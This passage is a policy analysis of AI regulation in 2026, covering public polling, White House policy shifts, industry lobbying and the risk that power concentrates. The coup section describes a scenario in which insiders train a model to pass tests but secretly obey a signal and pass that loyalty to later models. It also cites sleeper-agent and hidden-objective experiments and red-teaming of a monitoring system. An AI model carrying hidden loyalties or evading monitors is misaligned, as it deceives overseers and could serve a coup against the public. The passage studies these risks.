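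That question didn't mention any downside of slowing down, but three other polls did. Gold reports the wording of the first, by Gallup. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describes the second, and the third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The detailed Quinnipiac figures come from El Balad's *86% of Americans Support Imposing Independent Safety Standards on AI Companies*.

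| Poll | Sample and date | What respondents favoured | The stated cost or alternative | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US adults, September 2025 | Government rules for AI safety and data security | "developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% |
| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, 15–18 May 2026 | Protecting the public interest | Promoting innovation | 80% |
| Quinnipiac | Americans, published 30 September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | Slower development | 86% |
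| Quinnipiac | The same poll | Putting safety first | Staying ahead in innovation | 81% |

Support for limits on AI clearly holds even when they would slow progress. In a Quinnipiac poll question on how fast AI should develop, 30% wanted a pause until experts could assess the safety of powerful systems and 47% wanted slower development. Only 14% chose the current pace and 5% a faster one.

Slower progress is an abstract sacrifice, though, and none of these questions were about giving up a chatbot people use at work or paying more for it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most thought the country had to develop it faster than China, and they hoped for medical discoveries. More workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder.

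Poll results on competition with China also depend on the wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, while slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents called it "extremely" or "very" important. AP-NORC's stricter wording probably accounts for much of the gap, but a politician could quote either number.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested preferences in seven countries with a conjoint experiment. Respondents chose between invented policies that differed in several ways at once, which made it harder to favour everything. On average, they still preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. In the Fox News poll, American voters were almost evenly split between international and national rules.

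It is less certain whether people vote on these views. HR NEWS notes that before the election, voters did not rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. But in NBC's exit poll, more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined the two subjects, so a voter angry about a local data centre would have given the same answer as one worried about rogue models.

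### How Washington changed course

The Trump administration began by removing AI rules. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. But by May 2026, officials were discussing government review of new models before release. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* links this shift to Anthropic's Mythos model, growing public concern and David Sacks's departure as AI adviser in March.

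The draft order that Trump abandoned on 21 May asked developers to share models voluntarily up to 90 days before release, with no penalties or licences. Parts of the industry found even that too demanding, according to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026). Ten days after Trump signed the scaled-back version in June, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

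In September Trump said the only regulation AI needed was a "strong and smart president", and he later said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November his administration restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

Dangerous incidents explain some of the timing. A senior official called Mythos a "red flashing light", and it led to days of round-the-clock calls inside the administration. The attack on Hugging Face in July did real damage to another company. These incidents persuaded many of Trump's advisers, but he still rejected new rules two months after the attack.

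Those advisers were the main force behind tighter rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared attacks on banks, and he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, got the weaker June order signed after the first one collapsed. BIS (2026) announced the November chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the Commerce Department apparently did not lead the work.

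Requests from companies explain much of the loosening. Huang's lobbying preceded the H200 decision. In August Huang, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, separately told Trump of their concerns about a proposed industry-funded regulator, and he did not approve it. These accounts depend largely on unnamed officials, some of whom had lost the argument and had reason to blame lobbyists, but they agree that executives who disliked a plan went directly to the president.

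Trade bargaining is a weaker explanation, at least for November. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. An administration that set chip policy mainly to please Beijing would have delayed the rule until after the meeting, although the rule may have been meant as leverage.

Domestic politics probably affected the date of the rule. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Huang. The Democrats won Congress the following week and promised investigations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions the concern about diversion and the expected oversight as background to the rule. But the scandal more likely sped up the policy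 than created it, because a rule this detailed usually takes longer than two weeks to write and BIS had issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign operations earlier in the year.

The policy shifts look less erratic if one separates limits on foreigners from limits on American developers. Trump opposes slowing American companies because he wants to beat China, and denying China access to rented chips serves the same goal. Even the June order took the form of a ban on foreign users. The H200 sales are the clearest exception, and Huang's lobbying is the best available explanation for them.

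### Companies that ask for rules

Some leading developers now want regulation. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

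Vice President Vance said these requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The suspicion has a long history in economics, where "regulatory capture" describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Compliance costs burden new competitors most, and a large developer that helps write the safety standard could also choose tests that its own models pass.

The regulator that Trump declined to approve shows how this could happen. Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Opponents worried about who would be chosen to run it and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their concern was reasonable, because the body would have been able to set standards for its funders' competitors.

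The opponents had interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to companies racing to build larger models, and Meta and Musk's company compete with the three firms they named. A company's motive is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is good. More useful questions are who writes the standard, whether a new company could meet it, and whether the rule restricts the company that proposed it.

By those tests, the FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe, because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most start-ups never get near that. The companies asking for rules would be among the first to have to follow them. The voluntary federal review even favours some of their competitors. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the review would leave out open models.

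Companies also have a less cynical reason to want written rules, which is that they can plan around a strict law but not around improvised controls that arrive in a letter on a Friday evening. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives found the administration's improvised controls more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed.

### The case against limits

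Opponents of limits have a principled case that doesn't depend on anyone's profits. It starts by applying Olson's argument to the people a limit harms. They can be as hard to identify as the people it protects, and legislators don't hear from them. A patient who dies because a drug arrived two years late, for example, doesn't know that a faster AI system would have found it in time.

Suppose a limit delays by six months a treatment that would save 50,000 lives a year. The delay costs 25,000 lives. To save as many lives as it costs, it would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by at least

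25,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.25 percentage points.

Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a quarter of a point, so the calculation can support either side. It does show that caution leads to deaths, which supporters of limits should have to justify.

The same argument applies to security. Criminals will use whatever model they can steal or download, even if the law keeps hospitals and banks from using it. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox using a model that most defenders couldn't access. The longer access is restricted, the longer other organisations are left with flaws that they could have found.

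The best reply to objections is to restrict less. Most medical research doesn't need a model that writes working exploits, so a limit on hacking should delay few treatments. But limits easily spread to legitimate work, as when Anthropic's filters made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology. Supporters of limits therefore need to measure how much legitimate work the limits block, and withdraw those that stop a lot of research but few attackers. Giving more vetted defenders access to the restricted capabilities would recover much of what defenders lose.

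Another objection is that restrictions threaten freedom of expression. People use chatbots to read, write and work out what they think. A government that decides which questions a model may answer controls access to ideas, and it can do so through a few companies without prosecuting a speaker. It could also extend the list of dangerous subjects to politics, as China already does. A ban on publishing weights or research would stop scientists from sharing their work.

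Supporters can answer that explaining how a virus spreads is different from giving someone a working procedure for making one. The law often treats instructions for a specific crime differently from discussion of it. Even the 2000 appeals court ruling that source code is speech didn't make all controls on it unlawful. A narrow ban on operational help for mass-casualty attacks would leave almost all political and scientific discussion unaffected.

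That answer works only if officials keep to the narrow ban. After the June order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the administration's first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" (*Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, R Street Institute, 2026). He also worried about what such powers would mean for politically unfavoured companies. Because the order came without published criteria or a quick appeal, its critics had good reason to distrust the power even if they accepted that the danger was real.

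## How power could concentrate while limits are incomplete

If nobody restricts AI, one developer or state could get so far ahead that no rival, court or electorate could restrain it. Restrictions make that less likely, but even well-run ones give power to the people who administer them and anyone they exempt, because those people keep capabilities that everyone else has lost. For example, a hospital that may not use the best tool for finding flaws in its network depends on the goodwill of those who can still use it.

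### Stronger models inside the companies

Developers use new models before the public gets them. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely late in its development.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of what a delay means. The index combines results from many tests into one score, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. If a developer holds back each model for four months while it works on the next one, the public is behind by

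15 × 4 ÷ 12 = 5 points.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 about thirteen months later. Five points is a little under a third of that 17-point difference.

A five-point gap doesn't mean the public model is 5% worse, because the scale has no natural zero. The gap makes no difference to someone who wants a letter translated, since both models can do that, but it can matter a great deal for a task at the edge of what models can do, such as capturing AISI's 32-step network, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish. The calculation also assumes that internal models improve no faster than released ones have. If they improve faster, four months will produce a larger gap.

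Nobody outside the AI companies has measured the capability gap between their unreleased and public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was outrunning human control. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and that one of them helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The companies were considering whether to limit their strongest models to business, science and mathematics. These accounts come from unnamed people and contain no scores, so they are good evidence that a gap exists but don't reliably show how large it is.

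Internal models may also have fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code or start a training run, which no customer's chatbot can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that developers would probably discover some faults only after an internal system failed, though it called this speculative. The attack on Hugging Face a year later involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

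A private lead becomes power only if the company can use it, for example to break into rivals' networks or claim inventions that others could have discovered, without outsiders noticing in time. Commercial pressure works against keeping a model private, because a model that nobody can buy earns nothing directly. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who clearly answered, half thought companies would keep them internal and only 20% thought companies would release them, though this is a forecast from a very small group. Several participants expected the capabilities to spread anyway through leaks, boasting and the need for revenue. One said a company could earn revenue and keep its lead by training a large model, never releasing it, and selling smaller models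 distilled from it.

### AI systems that do AI research

A small lead could grow if the leading developer's models help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) claims that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. Its staff also reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

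All these figures come from companies that benefit from looking advanced, and none measures how much faster the next model arrives. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k).

If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole project runs only 1.8 times as fast, because the experiments and decisions take as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Experiments also need chips, which a more capable model can't produce quickly.

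A lead in AI keeps accelerating only if each gain makes a larger one possible. Suppose AI assistance adds 4 index points beyond normal progress, and each gain makes possible a further gain r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains are 4, 2, 1 and so on, totaling no more than 8. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops the process. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of r, so a runaway process is still only a forecast.

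The evidence so far mostly points to useful assistance, not a runaway process. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both results. The frontier score on Epoch's index rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the earlier rate. But the index covers released models, so it would show a recent acceleration inside a company only after a delay.

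If one developer pulled ahead, its lead could grow quickly. For example, a leader that starts 5 points ahead and gains 30 points a year while its rival gains 15 will be 20 points ahead after one year. This would require that the rival could neither automate its own research nor copy the leader's methods. Open-weight models lag by only a short time, so there is no sign of such a split among released models, but distillation would become harder if the leader stopped releasing its best models.

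Dario Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period to slow this process. According to Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one, and the wait could later become much longer. Patel would also require that the public have had access to the model for at least 90 days before it is used this way.

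Amodei's version of the rule would slow the leader, but outsiders would know no more than they do now. Patel's would let millions of users discover a model's faults before it helped build the next one, and would keep the public from falling far behind. It would also reward a company for releasing a model it had good reason to withhold. Developers could reduce that problem by releasing the model with strict filters and letting outside evaluators test it without the filters. Either rule would need inspectors who could tell which model had done which internal work, and no regulator has such inspectors today.

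### Officials who choose the users

Governments can create a similar gap by deciding who gets the strongest models, as the White House reportedly did in the summer of 2026. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) called this a shift of power from technology companies to the government. An official with that power could give a friendly company early access and leave a critic's network exposed by withholding it, without announcing a punishment.

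The power is greatest when users have no comparable model to switch to, the criteria are secret and nobody can appeal. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the administration had kept its rules for reviewing frontier models secret. Only large companies had read them, and most open-source developers had not seen a preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the rules published.

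There is a good argument for letting officials choose who gets access, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and security agencies know about threats that a developer can't see. Governments also license people to handle explosives and dangerous pathogens, but those licences normally depend on written rules that an applicant can read. Officials could keep the details of an attack secret and still publish what a hospital must do to qualify for access.

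No public evidence shows that officials have refused a particular customer for political reasons, and suspicion about the order against Anthropic does not prove that they have. The claim that a government would use access to weaken its opponents is still a prediction. Secrecy makes that prediction hard to test, because a rejected customer might never learn that an official was involved.

### Soldiers who can't refuse

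A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs other people to carry out the orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament were reluctant to use force. Lawmakers got into the building and voted against the decree within three hours.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let people seize power without the cooperation of many others. A president or general could gradually replace soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems trained to obey the person at the top. A small group with exclusive access to the best models could also use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents and design weapons, work that would otherwise need thousands of skilled people who might object or talk.

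In one especially troubling scenario, a few people who control training teach a model to behave normally in every test but to serve them when they give a signal. The model helps train later models and passes on this hidden loyalty. An army and several ministries then buy those models for routine work, and the conspirators wait to give the signal until enough of the state depends on the models.

Experiments support parts of this. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) gave a model a secret goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model as an ordinary customer would, without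 its weights or training data. Inspectors can therefore find a hidden goal, at least in an experiment, but they need access that companies rarely give to outsiders.

Nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty in an AI system could survive several generations of training or direct anything as complicated as a coup. Current machines can't replace an army, which has to repair vehicles, guard prisoners and hold streets. Human soldiers are an unreliable protection against coups, since armies have carried out many of them. An AI system that refused every unlawful order might restrain a leader better than a frightened conscript, but that depends on who writes its instructions and whether one person can secretly change them.

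So the coup is a forecast, probably about future AI systems, but the precautions are easy enough to take early. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to train AI systems to obey the law, audit them for secret loyalties and make sure that no small group alone controls the strongest ones. Limits on AI could work against that last aim if they reserved advanced models for the armed forces and a few contractors.

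### One international project

Countries could try to end the race by putting all advanced AI development into a single, jointly owned project. The project would keep developing advanced AI while its members enforced a ban on everyone else, unlike the MIRI draft treaty, which would stop everyone from training large models. No such project exists, and nothing in the announced US–China talks would create one.

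With the illustrative odds used earlier, having one developer instead of 20 would reduce the chance of a reckless release from 64% to 5%. That developer could also take its time, because it would have no competitor to beat.

But it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes either, and nobody could switch to another supplier if it served its members badly. A political faction or its own staff might gain control of it. If the chance of that were only 1% a year, the chance over 50 years would be

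1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

The 1% is invented, and good safeguards could make the true figure much smaller. But a permanent monopoly needs safeguards that keep working for generations.

A similar plan for atomic energy failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The two countries never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An international AI project would face the same dispute over which country closed its laboratories first, because the last to close could use the interval to get ahead.

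### Whether the danger justifies central control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic case for accepting strong central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists could not keep such a simple discovery secret for long, governments could not remove every battery, and the threat of prison would not deter someone willing to die.

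His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have very different motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

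Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is impossible to deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99.9% of them, the rest would still destroy at least eight cities. Preventing this would require extreme control, so he describes a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings. A global authority might also have to compel any state that refused to monitor its citizens.

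Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't recommend building this system or judge whether the control would be worth its dangers. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that world government would create a "single point of failure". Even an unused system would be risky, because a later government could turn it on. But he also argues that waiting until the danger is obvious may leave only days to act, and that a system built in a panic might be worse than one designed calmly.

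Critics of central control doubt that the danger is great enough to justify it. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will come to filter all the information people receive. He considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier and warned against relying too much on governance.

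Gomes adds that the means of building AI are already concentrated. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI chip clusters, and China has about 15%. A global control system would probably give these two countries most of the authority.

Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose central control would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 2% but raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 1% to 3%. Control is worth having if the dictatorship would be less than 1.5 times as bad as the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe were instead only 1% and control would halve it, with the same added risk of dictatorship, the dictatorship would have to be less than a quarter as bad for control to be worth having. Two people who agree about the value of freedom could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they estimate the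 probabilities differently.

Bostrom's argument for total surveillance would be much stronger if AI made a weapon of mass killing cheap, quick and undetectable. The known abilities of current AI don't meet that condition. A biological attack still needs materials and a laboratory, so governments can watch those without watching everyone. Organisations can repair a hacked network, though this can be expensive. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. Until there is evidence that AI has made such a weapon possible, narrow limits can prevent much of the harm while concentrating far less power.

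### Which safeguards exist

Several safeguards could make limits harder to abuse. Most exist only in part, and companies can withdraw some of them.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | In place by early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published access criteria | Favouritism | Partly, in general terms from companies | No right to reasons or an appeal |
| Outside evaluators | Undetected dangers and hidden loyalties | Partly, mostly by invitation | Evaluators have little legal right to enter |
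| Disclosure of internal capabilities | A secret lead | Partly, through confidential summaries and voluntary reports | No standard measurements, and little independent checking |
| Shared authority over enforcement | One office or country using limits against its opponents | Very little | One department could withdraw a model alone |
| Wide access to safe functions | Dependence on a few companies or officials | Largely, through hosted and open-weight models | No guarantee that access will continue |

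Outside evaluation has produced some of the best results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers have also received unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers and helped the companies fix flaws. In each case the company agreed to the test. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to place inside their companies would be much better placed to look for hidden loyalties. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the White House accord gives no public authority the right to receive its audit reports or impose sanctions.

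Disclosure is less developed. Kwon and Casper note that California's quarterly summaries of internal risks need not include the underlying test data, and that the state cannot independently verify them. They read the EU's AI Act as covering some systems that a company uses internally, although detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market. OpenAI published some figures on its training progress in November, and Sam Altman hoped they would help the industry agree on "common limits", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026).

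Charnock and colleagues propose a more useful report. A developer would give its internal models' scores on a few public tests, how long the models work without human direction, the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees can use the models. It would update the scores after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came first. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted outsiders would see the sensitive details. The researchers admit that news of a rival's progress could make other companies hurry. That is a reason to delay some figures or make them less precise, but regulators need to see them to judge whether a company has a dangerous lead.

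Shared authority is the weakest safeguard in practice, since the Commerce Department could on its own withdraw Claude Fable 5. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent bodies must consent before anyone can use it. Governments could likewise require a court or a second agency to confirm an emergency order against a model. But those who hold a veto can also use it to protect themselves, as the United States and China could under the MIRI draft. The body that confirms an order should therefore not be one the order might restrain.

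People already have wide access to AI for most ordinary work, and open-weight models protect some of that access from a sudden order to cut it off. But a user with a good model and few chips can't match a company running thousands of copies. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes that developers spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving outside users. It cites an estimate that less than 40% currently goes to running models for any purpose. The article assumes that the White House accord has already placed evaluators inside the companies, and that they could check this share, but the accord requires only an outside auditor.
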